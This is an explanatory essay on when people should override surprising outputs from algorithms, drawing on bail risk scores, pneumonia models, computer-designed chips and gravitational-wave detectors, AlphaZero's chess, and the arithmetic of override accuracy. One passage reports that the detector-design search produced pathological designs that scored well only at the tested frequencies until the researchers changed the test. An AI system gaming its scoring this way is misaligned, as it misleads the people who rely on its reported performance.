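# When to override a surprising result from an algorithm

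## What is an override, and what makes a finding counterintuitive?

Algorithms now supply predictions in job screening, medical diagnosis, bail hearings and many other settings where a person still makes the final decision. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure that turns information about a case into a prediction, recommendation or design. An override is a human decision to replace or ignore that output when it would otherwise have taken effect.

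Overrides are common. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines the decisions of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges receive a risk score, which estimates how likely each defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, and a recommendation to release or detain. They frequently went against the recommendation, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones. Some judges may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants but want to release fewer of them. Others dispute the prediction itself. To tell these motives apart, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge differs from the algorithm only in how many people she wants to release, the rate of misconduct among released defendants will be the same for both.

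A judge may dispute the prediction because she has private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. Or the output may just look wrong to her. The second case is harder, because an output that looks wrong may be an error or may be correct in a way she did not expect.

### Fitting and testing

Most predictive algorithms are fitted to past cases. Someone collects cases with known outcomes, chooses which facts about each case to use, and has a computer find the weights on those facts that best predict the outcome. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, defines a "proper" linear model this way, and gives a graduate student's grade average as an example of an outcome. Linear models are the simplest family. More elaborate models replace the weights with curves or many layers of calculation, but they are also fitted to past cases.

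A medical example shows the steps. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, to predict each patient's probability of death. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Each record held 46 facts, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and features of the chest X-ray. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 of the patients and measured accuracy on the remaining 4,352. This is called a held-out test because it uses cases that played no part in building the algorithm.

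The test on held-out cases is necessary because a flexible model can fit coincidences in its training data. Suppose the only four training patients with a certain combination of sodium level and heart rate all happened to die. A flexible enough model will assign that combination a very high risk, which raises its accuracy on the training patients, but the combination may mean nothing in new patients. Fitting such coincidences inflates accuracy on the training cases, sometimes badly, but not on held-out cases.

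Caruana and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Their best model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, an older linear method.

The held-out patients, though, came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. The test therefore measured how well the models predict under those conditions, but gave no information about patients whom doctors would treat differently. Selbst and Barocas (2018) remark in their law-review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a held-out test can fail to predict real-world performance for countless reasons, yet practitioners regard such validation as the main justification for using a model.

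### What a person can reject

The narrowest override rejects a single output and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a doctor might admit a pneumonia patient whom the model rates as low risk. Admitting her may save her life, but if the doctor is wrong, the patient spends unnecessary nights in hospital, which carries its own danger for people with weak immune systems.

A person can also reject a learned pattern, a relationship that the model applies to every case of a given kind. In the pneumonia data, the models that Caruana and colleagues fitted predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma than for otherwise similar patients. Their preferred type of model adds up separate terms, one for each fact plus a few for pairs of facts, so an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to raise the risk. That edit changes the score of every asthmatic patient for as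 long as the hospital uses the model, including patients whose scores no doctor would have questioned, so it can correct or damage all of those scores at once.

Designs and plans are another kind of result. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an article from the University of Southern California's engineering school, describes how doctoral student Vinay Chenna and his professor, Hossein Hashemi, use an algorithm to design radio chips. The algorithm divides the chip into a grid of tiny pixels across up to seven layers of metal. It starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the circuit after each change, and keeps the change if performance improves. It uses no training data. One resulting amplifier has stages that look wrong by textbook standards, but according to the article, the amplifier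 as a whole performs at a level that conventional approaches had not reached.

An engineer who throws out such a layout loses a better amplifier, perhaps without anyone ever noticing, but does not misjudge a patient or defendant. Unlike the doctor, the engineer can also build the design and measure it before anyone depends on it. A commercial foundry has fabricated Chenna's chips. But it is hard to override only part of a design, because redrawing one odd-looking stage in the textbook manner creates a new circuit that nobody has simulated or measured.

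### Counterintuitive, inaccurate, unexplained, unfair

A finding is counterintuitive when a competent person would have judged it wrong before seeing evidence of its accuracy. Such a finding may be true or false. People who call a result "crazy" may mean that it surprised them, that it is false, that nobody can explain it, or that it is unjust, and these complaints require different responses.

The asthma pattern is counterintuitive because doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous, yet in the records asthmatic patients died less often. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below that of the general population. So the pattern was counterintuitive even though it described the records accurately, had an explanation, and treated nobody unjustly merely by being true. *Intelligible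 Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, calls learning such a pattern "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer that wants only to forecast deaths under the usual care could use the pattern unchanged, but it could be a terrible guide for a hospital deciding whom to send home.

Findings can also be intuitive and inaccurate. Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition leads people to endorse false discoveries that fit what they already believe, and they offer some evidence from their own experience. They discuss an image model that distinguished wolves from huskies largely by whether there was snow in the photograph. While writing, they disagreed about which animal appeared in the snow and had to look it up, so the explanation would have convinced them equally well with the animals swapped.

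"Unexplained" has two meanings that are easily confused. A model may contain so many interlocking rules that no person can follow them, which Selbst and Barocas call inscrutability. Or a rule may be easy to understand while the reason for it is unclear. They cite a finding that employees who install a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stay longer in their jobs, and we can only guess why. Few people would have had a view on browsers and job tenure for this finding to contradict, so it is not quite counterintuitive. Selbst and Barocas prefer the word "nonintuitive" for such findings, about which people have no intuition. Their other, imagined example is a pneumonia model that relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer. A doctor can weigh medical knowledge against the asthma pattern, but has only a feeling that the skin-cancer pattern is odd.

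People can explain some surprising machine-made designs but not others. Chenna told Gruet that he and Hashemi have no explanation for why their geometries work. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, the physicists Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) ran a computer search over possible layouts for the instruments that detect gravitational waves, the faint distortions of space that colliding black holes and similar events send out. In simulation, 50 of the layouts were more sensitive than a planned next-generation detector, even after the team had tuned that detector's settings for the same targets. Many of the layouts looked unorthodox, but when the team analyzed several, they could say what the odd parts did. One layout feeds two 36-watt lasers into the detector's arms from the side, whereas the human design splits the beam of a single 152-watt laser.

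Judging a model unfair does not depend on being surprised by it either. Selbst and Barocas discuss a hypothetical from James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich in which a model ranks job applicants by their taste in music. Musical taste correlates with both job performance and membership of a group protected by discrimination law. The ranking might pass every held-out test, but an employer would still have to ask whether using it was fair. A lending model that marks down everyone from a poor district would surprise few people, yet many would think it unjust. Someone who overrides a model because it is unfair may still fully accept its predictions.

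### Counting errors

Measuring a model's accuracy takes more than one number. Suppose a model labels 200 of 1,000 pneumonia patients high risk and the other 800 low risk, with the results below. Of the 1,000 patients, 109 die, which is about the death rate in the records that Caruana and colleagues used. The other figures are invented.

| Model's label | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
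| High risk | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Low risk | 29 | 771 | 800 |
| Total | 109 | 891 | 1,000 |

The 120 survivors with a high-risk label are false positives, because the model raised an alarm and the event did not happen. The 29 deaths with a low-risk label are false negatives, because the event happened without an alarm. Together they make 149 errors in 1,000 outputs, so the base rate of error, the share of all outputs that are wrong, is 14.9%.

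A rule that labels every patient low risk errs only on the 109 who die, so its error rate is 10.9%, lower than the model's. But the rule is useless because it identifies none of the patients who need a hospital bed. A method can have a low overall error rate and still make many of the errors that matter most.

The chance of error also depends on which label the doctor sees. Of the 800 low-risk labels, 29 are wrong, or 3.6%. Of the high-risk labels, 60% are wrong if "wrong" means that the patient survived, but patients with that label still die at nearly four times the average rate. A doctor deciding whether to override a low-risk label should start from the 3.6%, then ask whether anything about this patient makes an error more likely.

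### Two opposite risks

An output that looks wrong may be an error or a correct surprise, so people risk a mistake whether they accept it or reject it. The same system can produce both kinds of output. Princeton University (2025) reported that a research group there, led by the engineer Sengupta, uses AI to produce chip layouts that often defy intuition and outperform traditional ones. According to Electronics For You, a trade publication, Sengupta said that the AI sometimes generates flawed configurations, so people still have to check its work.

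Experiments can measure how often people make each mistake. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants identified animals and compared crowds with the help of machine recommendations. They rejected 9.5% of the correct recommendations and only 28.7% of the incorrect ones. They were somewhat more likely to reject errors that the researchers had classed as abnormal. In the animal task, they rejected 28.4% of abnormal errors and 15.4% of normal ones, and in the crowd task the figures were 40.6% and 30.3%. Even so, they accepted more than half of the abnormal errors in both tasks.

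Workers can also filter out wrong scores in practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call screeners at a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the score they saw was a wrong estimate, although overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

Researchers have named the habit behind each mistake. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes algorithm aversion as a preference for human judgment even when the algorithm performs better. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

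The claim at issue is that surprise alone is weak evidence against an algorithm with a good measured record. "Surprise alone" excludes the broken-leg case, in which a person knows a rare, plain and decisive fact that is missing from the algorithm's data. A "good measured record" means that the algorithm has done well in tests on cases like the present one, for the purpose it now serves. The asthma pattern would lack such a record if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. Surprise is still some evidence of error, so a surprising output may well justify a second look. Whether the claim holds depends on how often the surprising outputs of such algorithms are right, and on how well people can identify the wrong ones.

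## How can an algorithm be right about something that looks wrong?

There are at least four ways for an algorithm to reach a correct answer that a competent person would reject. It may add up many weak cues, pick out factors that matter only in combination, apply a rule more consistently than a person can, or search among designs nobody would have thought of.

### Many weak cues

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A doctor can check ten signs, each of which appears in 60% of patients with the disease and 40% of patients without it. Each sign is therefore 1.5 times as common in patients with the disease, a figure statisticians call its likelihood ratio. Finding one sign multiplies the odds by 1.5, making them 1.5 to 9. This raises the chance of disease from 10% to 14%, which few doctors would consider a reason to treat someone.

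If a patient has all ten signs, and the signs are independent, the odds go up by a factor of 1.5 ten times, or about 57.7 in total. They end at 57.7 to 9, about 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. A doctor who asks why the model gives such a high figure will get a list of ten facts that each sound too trivial to mention. Experience is unlikely to help her, because such patients are rare. Out of 10,000 patients, about seven have all ten signs, and six of those seven have the disease.

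"Independent" means that among the sick, having one sign makes no other sign more or less likely, and that the same holds among the healthy. Real signs often overlap. If all ten measure the same underlying condition, so that a patient with one always has the rest, they provide no more evidence than one sign does, and the right answer is still 14%. If they come as five pairs of duplicates, the right answer is 46%. A model that assumed independence would report 86% in both cases, and that surprising result would be an error. Fitting all the weights together on past outcomes lets a computer discount the overlap, provided there are enough cases. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies in held-out patients will show whether it did. Dependence can also raise the probability that a patient with all ten signs is sick above 86%, as when healthy people who have one sign rarely have another.

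Dawes argues that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and bad at combining them. In one of his examples, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. But the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them. The regression's prediction would often have differed from a doctor's own overall impression, which was almost useless as a forecast.

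Dawes also tried to predict how happy couples were from how often they made love minus how often they argued. Among 27 people at the University of Oregon who kept records, this difference had a correlation of 0.40 with their self-rated happiness, although neither rate was statistically significant alone. The sample was small, but other researchers found the same pattern in Missouri and Texas.

### Factors that matter only in combination

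Adding up cues fails when the meaning of one cue depends on another. Suppose 1,000 patients are split into four groups of 250 by which of two drugs they take, if any. The figures are invented and show each group's risk of death.

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 30% | 10% |
| With drug A | 10% | 30% |

Either drug alone cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, but the two cancel each other out, so patients who take both have a 30% risk. The average risk is 20% among patients who take drug A and 20% among those who do not, and the same is true of drug B. Anyone who studies the drugs one at a time in these records will conclude that neither has an effect. A linear model with one fixed weight for each drug will assign 20% to everybody, while a model that can also give a weight to the pair will get all four groups right. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction.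 The 30% for patients taking both looks like a mistake to a doctor who knows that each drug works alone.

The association with each drug vanishes completely only because the groups are equal in size. If one patient in ten took drug B, whether or not they took drug A, drug A would appear to cut the risk from 28% to 12%. Doctors would rightly conclude that drug A helps most people, but they would be wrong about the minority on drug B, whose risk it triples. Rules of thumb like this, which are sound on average but backwards for some patients, are probably more common in practice than associations that vanish completely.

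A computer can check for far more interactions than people can. The pneumonia records described earlier held 46 facts per patient, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. But at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 52 of those pairs would pass by chance even if none mattered. A surprising interaction therefore needs to be tested on held-out data even more than a surprising single factor does.

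Interactions may also matter less often than people expect. Dawes describes an experiment in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and grayness. The experimenters' formula multiplied these features together in pairs, so it consisted entirely of interactions. Yet adding the three features with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with an average of 0.84 for people's estimates. Addition can work this well when more of each feature means a higher value, whatever the other features are. It is useless in the drug example because drug B reverses the effect of drug A.

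### The same answer every time

A fixed model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. People do not, and this difference can make the model more accurate. Dawes discusses bootstrapping, in which a researcher fits a linear model to an expert's own judgments and then uses the model in place of the expert. The model is fitted without the true outcomes and has no information that the expert lacks, yet it still tends to predict those outcomes better than she does.

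In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades, while linear models fitted to those predictions correlated 0.50. In another study, 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and the models were more accurate than 26 of them.

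The usual explanation is that a model keeps the expert's general policy and drops the effects of mood, order and irrelevant detail. For example, suppose an expert's policy would have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome if she applied it perfectly, but half the variance in her judgments is noise. Her actual correlation would be 0.50 times the square root of one half, or about 0.35, which is close to the Illinois result.

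Dawes and a colleague also built models with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each fact should count. In the Illinois study these models averaged 0.51, about the same as the models of the judges, and equal weights reached 0.60. So the models of the judges did not succeed by capturing subtle expertise. It seems to be enough to know whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction and to apply that knowledge every time.

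In one disputed exception, people predicted slightly better than models of their own judgments. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the models. A later reanalysis rescaled some skewed financial ratios and found that most of the models did better than the officers they were based on.

If a person's judgments vary this much, her sense that an output is strange varies too. On Tuesday she might reject a score that she would have given on Monday. But a consistent model also repeats its mistakes, as the pneumonia model would have done with every asthmatic patient.

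### Search without human conventions

Engineers usually start from layouts that have worked before. They also like symmetry and tidy parts, partly because other people have to understand the result. A computer search that scores designs only on performance gives no extra credit for being familiar, symmetrical or tidy.

Krenn and colleagues designed their gravitational-wave detectors with a search like this. One laser, two light detectors and only four mirrors or beamsplitters, which divide a beam of light in two, can be arranged in about 3,000 different layouts. With ten mirrors or beamsplitters, there are more than 100 million. Nobody can try them all, so the team wrote a general template, a grid of beamsplitters with four mirrors around each. The template has up to 463 adjustable numbers for settings such as distances, laser power and the transparency of mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent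 is the same as removing it, so a computer can change the layout of the whole instrument by making small changes to numbers.

The team's program, Urania, began with thousands of settings, many of them random. It ran 1,000 optimizations in parallel, changing the settings to improve the simulated sensitivity and keeping the changes that worked. A separate routine deleted parts that made no difference. Finding the published designs took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

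Rana Adhikari, one of the three physicists, had earlier led the team that optimized LIGO, the American observatory that detected the first gravitational wave in 2015. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he describes the first outputs as "alien things" without symmetry or beauty. The researchers cleaned them up, but the result still baffled them. Adhikari says that if a student had brought him the design, he would have answered, "No, no, that's ridiculous."

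The design sent light through an additional ring, three kilometers long, between the main instrument and the detector that reads the signal. After months of trying to understand why this helped, the team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out in theory decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. The design was strange to people who build detectors, but it was consistent with physics already in the literature. Other designs remain obscure. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the techniques are still "completely alien" to the researchers.

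Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about the idea. The paper's much larger figures compare the new designs with the tuned next-generation detector, not with LIGO as it stands. The best general-purpose design is up to 4.2 times as sensitive. For signals from neutron stars that have just merged, the best design is 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that can pick up signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space, so Krenn and colleagues project a similar increase in the number of detected events.

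All of these gains, including Adhikari's, are calculated. The main comparison also left out thermal noise from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. When the team calculated this noise for the designs with very short light paths, it was "unacceptably high". They had to optimize those designs again, raising the minimum length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters. Another common feature is a pair of separate lasers, whose beams would have to stay in step with a precision that may be difficult to achieve with current technology. The physicists suggest splitting the beam of a single laser instead.

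The same search also produced designs that would have earned excellent scores but been poor detectors. Urania scores each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, it found what the team calls pathological solutions, which had very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies. The physicists recognized the problem and changed the test, but they could not have distinguished these designs from good ones by how odd the layouts looked.

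Later projects have made the search faster and broader. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to replace the slow physics simulator. Within hours, their method found better designs than the older optimizer found in five days. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) introduces IfoScout, a system that learns by trial and error from a score. It can therefore handle choices that do not vary smoothly, such as materials, within limits that people set. Both projects still evaluate designs by simulation, and a neural network that approximates a simulator can add errors.

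### A design that reached the laboratory

A design from another of Krenn's projects has passed a physical test. It concerns entanglement, in which two photons share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. Physicists long assumed that entangled particles had to start out in the same place. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed an exception called entanglement swapping. It starts with two entangled pairs of photons, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C destroys those two photons and leaves A and D entangled, although A and D were never in the same place.

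Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus, a program for designing optics experiments, to look for the best way to do this. PyTheus represents an experiment as a network, calculates the quantum state it would produce, and adjusts the network until that state matches the desired one. The resulting design looked nothing like Zeilinger's. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. His team then showed through a separate mathematical analysis that the design would work.

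The design needs no entangled pairs at the start and no joint measurement. Four sources each occasionally emit a pair of photons, and the photons from different sources travel along the same four paths. If a detector on every path registers one photon, then either sources 1 and 2 fired or sources 3 and 4 did, and nothing about the photons reveals which. The photons on the two outer paths are both vertically polarized in one case and both horizontally polarized in the other. Under quantum mechanics, two indistinguishable possibilities combine into one state, and here that state entangles the two outer photons.

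Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, built the experiment at Nanjing University. They used a standard test in which a quantity called S cannot exceed 2 if ordinary, non-quantum correlations explain the results, and measured 2.27, with an uncertainty of 0.08. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the ideal entangled state, their photons scored 0.868. When they detected only one of the two inner photons, the score fell to 0.614, still above their test's threshold of 0.5 for entanglement.

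Krenn is a co-author of the Nanjing paper, so the experiment was not a fully independent check. But it tested the idea on real photons, while the detector designs have not been tested experimentally. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) has since extended the idea to more complicated entangled states.

### Move 37 and AlphaZero's chess

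Board games offer an easier test, because each game has a result. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win the game.

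It is less clear how much the move proves. AlphaGo was the stronger player and might have won the game with a conventional move. Hassabis also leads the company that made the program. Humans can evidently find strange and excellent moves too. In the fourth game Lee played one with the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and it helped him to his only win.

AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, asked whether it had learned anything that top players could be taught. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from inferior lines, and treated that direction as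 a candidate concept.

The researchers trained a weaker version of the network on examples of each candidate concept and kept the concept only if the weaker version learned from them. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in the study. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

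| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and one of them solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practiced without seeing AlphaZero's lines. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study shows that strong players can learn to anticipate the program's choices. The evidence that those choices are good comes mainly from AlphaZero's record of winning.

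*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what the players had to learn. White has a strong attack on the black king, and most players would continue it by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to start regrouping on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. In the paper's preprint, the researchers observe that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. The researchers suspect that players fell back on familiar strategies even after they had understood the new idea.

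AlphaZero makes some surprising moves, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network encodes many concepts that human players already use.

### The missing count

These stories became famous because the strange design or move succeeded. If the Nanjing experiment had failed, Krenn's first reaction would have been an ordinary case of a physicist spotting a bad design, and few people would have heard of it. The cases show that a result can look wrong to an expert and still be right, but not how often that happens.

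The detectors show why the number of successes is not enough to tell how often an algorithm's strange designs are good. Krenn and colleagues put their winning designs in a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, which includes only designs that beat the tuned human design in simulation. (The paper gives the total as 50, although its breakdown by target adds up to 59.) The collection would look the same whether the 50 winners came from 100 strange candidates, half of them good, or from 50,000, with one in a thousand good.

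The chess study reports how many candidate concepts were discarded, but this is not a count of errors. A concept may fail to help a weaker network because it is useless, or correct but hard to teach.

To measure how often outputs that look wrong turn out to be right, researchers would have to ask experts which outputs look wrong before anyone knows the results, then test all of those outputs and report the failures along with the successes. No published study appears to have done this for machine-made designs or game moves. The evidence on predictions is better in one respect, since the comparisons that Dawes reviews cover whole sets of cases and not just the memorable ones. But they give only overall accuracy, without separating the predictions that surprised the experts from those the experts would have made anyway.

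The missing rate matters less when people can check a result before they rely on it. Krenn did not need to know how often PyTheus was right, because his team could analyze the design itself. A doctor who sees an 86% risk score for a patient who seems well may have no comparable check, so she has to decide partly based on how often such scores turn out to be right.

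## Why does rejecting the surprising results cancel the benefit?

A doctor who cannot check a strange score might follow the algorithm when its answer seems right to her and her own judgment when it does not. Over many cases, this leaves her exactly as accurate as she would have been without the algorithm.

### The argument from disagreement

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. If they agree, it makes no difference whose answer she follows, so the algorithm can improve her accuracy only when they disagree. If she accepts its answer only when it "seems right", meaning that she would have given the same answer herself, she rejects it every time they disagree. Her final answers are then the same as her original ones.

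Suppose the doctor and the algorithm each judge the same 1,000 patients, with these invented results.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The doctor alone gets 800 right and the algorithm gets 900. They disagree on 200 patients, and the algorithm is right on 150 of those and the doctor on the other 50. Someone who could pick the right side in every disagreement would get 950. Choosing between the two answers cannot help with the last 50 patients, because both answers are wrong.

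Under her cautious policy, the doctor gets 800 cases right, made up of the 750 where both she and the algorithm are right and the 50 where only she is. She avoids every error she could spot in the algorithm's results, but she also rejects the 150 correct answers that were the whole reason for consulting the algorithm.

Experts do seem to favor advice that agrees with them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes an experiment in which pathologists gave more weight to AI advice when it matched their own mistaken first judgments than when it conflicted with them. The matching advice also made them more confident. A doctor who did the same would gain nothing from the algorithm in the 50 cases where both are wrong, and would become more confident in her mistakes.

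This argument applies only to the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. An algorithm that always agrees with the doctor might still save her time. If the answer is a number, she can move her estimate partway toward the algorithm's, and the average of two estimates is sometimes closer to the truth than either. A doctor who looks again when a result surprises her isn't following the policy of rejecting surprising results, since she may change her mind.

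### Correcting errors and spoiling right answers

Most people who review an algorithm's output accept some surprising results and reject others. Suppose a reviewer with the doctor's accuracy overrides the algorithm in 100 of the 200 disagreements. She corrects an error in 40 of them and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in the other 60. She ends with 900 + 40 − 60 = 880 right answers, which is 80 more than she would get alone but 20 fewer than the algorithm would get without her.

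Her choices show some skill. If she had picked 100 of the disagreements at random, she would on average have corrected 25 errors and spoiled 75 right answers, leaving 850 right answers in total. She can truthfully report that the algorithm has made her more accurate and that she has caught 40 of its mistakes, but neither fact shows that her overrides are worth having.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*. When the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer they both gave, the two together do better than either alone if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right.

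They compared this rule with data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, radiologists classifying knee lesions on MRI scans kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times (87% of all disagreements) and were right in 202 of those cases (46%). Their first answers were 76% accurate and the AI's were 80% accurate, but their final decisions were only 77% accurate. This is close to the accuracy expected from the argument from disagreement when people nearly always keep their own answer.

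The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of the seven studies, and in all four the accuracy of the final decisions fell between the two. In the other three, the clinicians were initially slightly more accurate than the AI, and the final decisions were more accurate than either. Several of the AI systems, including the one for knee scans, were simulated, so their errors may have been easier or harder to spot than those of real systems.

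The loss can be larger than in the knee study. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment with a model that was right 90% of the time. Participants who saw its judgments were right only 76% of the time, so mistaken overrides must have outnumbered correct ones by 14 per 100 judgments.

### When a single override is worth making

Counting right answers treats all errors as equally bad. A more general rule needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that the algorithm is wrong, given that the reviewer objects to its answer. Let G be the gain from a correct override and L the loss from a mistaken one. An override then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

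p > L / (L + G).

If G and L are equal, p must exceed one half. In the example, the algorithm is wrong in 10% of all cases, in 25% of the cases where the reviewer disagrees with it, and in 40% of the cases where she disagrees strongly enough to act. Her strong disagreement is good evidence of an error, since it quadruples the chance of one, but an override is still more likely to do harm than good.

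The same calculation has a long history in medicine as a way to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer and gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is sick and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Replacing B with G and H with L gives L/(L + G). In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further thresholds for cases where the doctor could order a test first.

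The rule judges an override by what the reviewer could have known when she made it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly distinguishes between judging a person's reliance on an AI by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. At equal stakes, all 100 of the reviewer's overrides were bad bets, including the 40 that turned out well, which she will probably remember as proof of her judgment.

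### Why a better algorithm needs a more precise reviewer

In practice a reviewer seldom knows p, but an organization can often estimate it from two other rates. The detection rate, d, is the share of the algorithm's errors that she overrides. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of its right answers that she overrides. If e is the base rate of error, she corrects a fraction de of all cases and spoils a fraction f(1 − e). Her overrides do more good than harm when Gde is greater than Lf(1 − e), which means

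d / f > (L / G) × (1 − e) / e.

The reviewer in the example corrects 40 of the algorithm's 100 errors and makes 60 of its 900 right answers wrong. Her detection rate is 40% and her false-alarm rate is 6.7%, a ratio of 6. With equal stakes and a 10% error rate, the ratio would have to be above 9 for her overrides to do more good than harm.

The required ratio rises steeply as the algorithm improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. It is 4 for an algorithm that errs 20% of the time, 19 at an error rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. The table shows the outcomes per 1,000 cases if the same reviewer keeps the same two rates with each algorithm.

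| Algorithm's error rate | Right without review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 80 | 53 | 827 | 60% |
| 10% | 900 | 40 | 60 | 880 | 40% |
| 5% | 950 | 20 | 63 | 907 | 24% |
| 1% | 990 | 4 | 66 | 928 | 6% |

The reviewer helps if the algorithm is wrong in more than one case in seven, and does harm if it is wrong less often. So if a hospital switches to a better model and its reviewers keep working the same way, their oversight may go from useful to doing more harm than good, even though no one is doing their job worse.

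The table probably overstates how well she would do, since the errors that remain in a better system can also be harder to see. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). A face-recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold prevents many false matches, but those that remain are pairs of strangers who look very alike. The researchers showed 801 untrained people false matches from four commercial algorithms, mixed with genuine matches. These reviewers missed 8.5% of the false matches that occur at low thresholds and 21% of those that occur at high ones.

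The same reviewers failed to recognize about 33% of the genuine matches. That figure overstates the error rate in everyday use, because the researchers had picked the genuine pairs with the lowest scores, and three-quarters of the pairs each reviewer saw were of different people, which may have encouraged the answer "different". Reviewers also did not know what the algorithm had decided. Still, the usefulness of a reviewer who catches 79% of false matches also depends on how many true matches she rejects.

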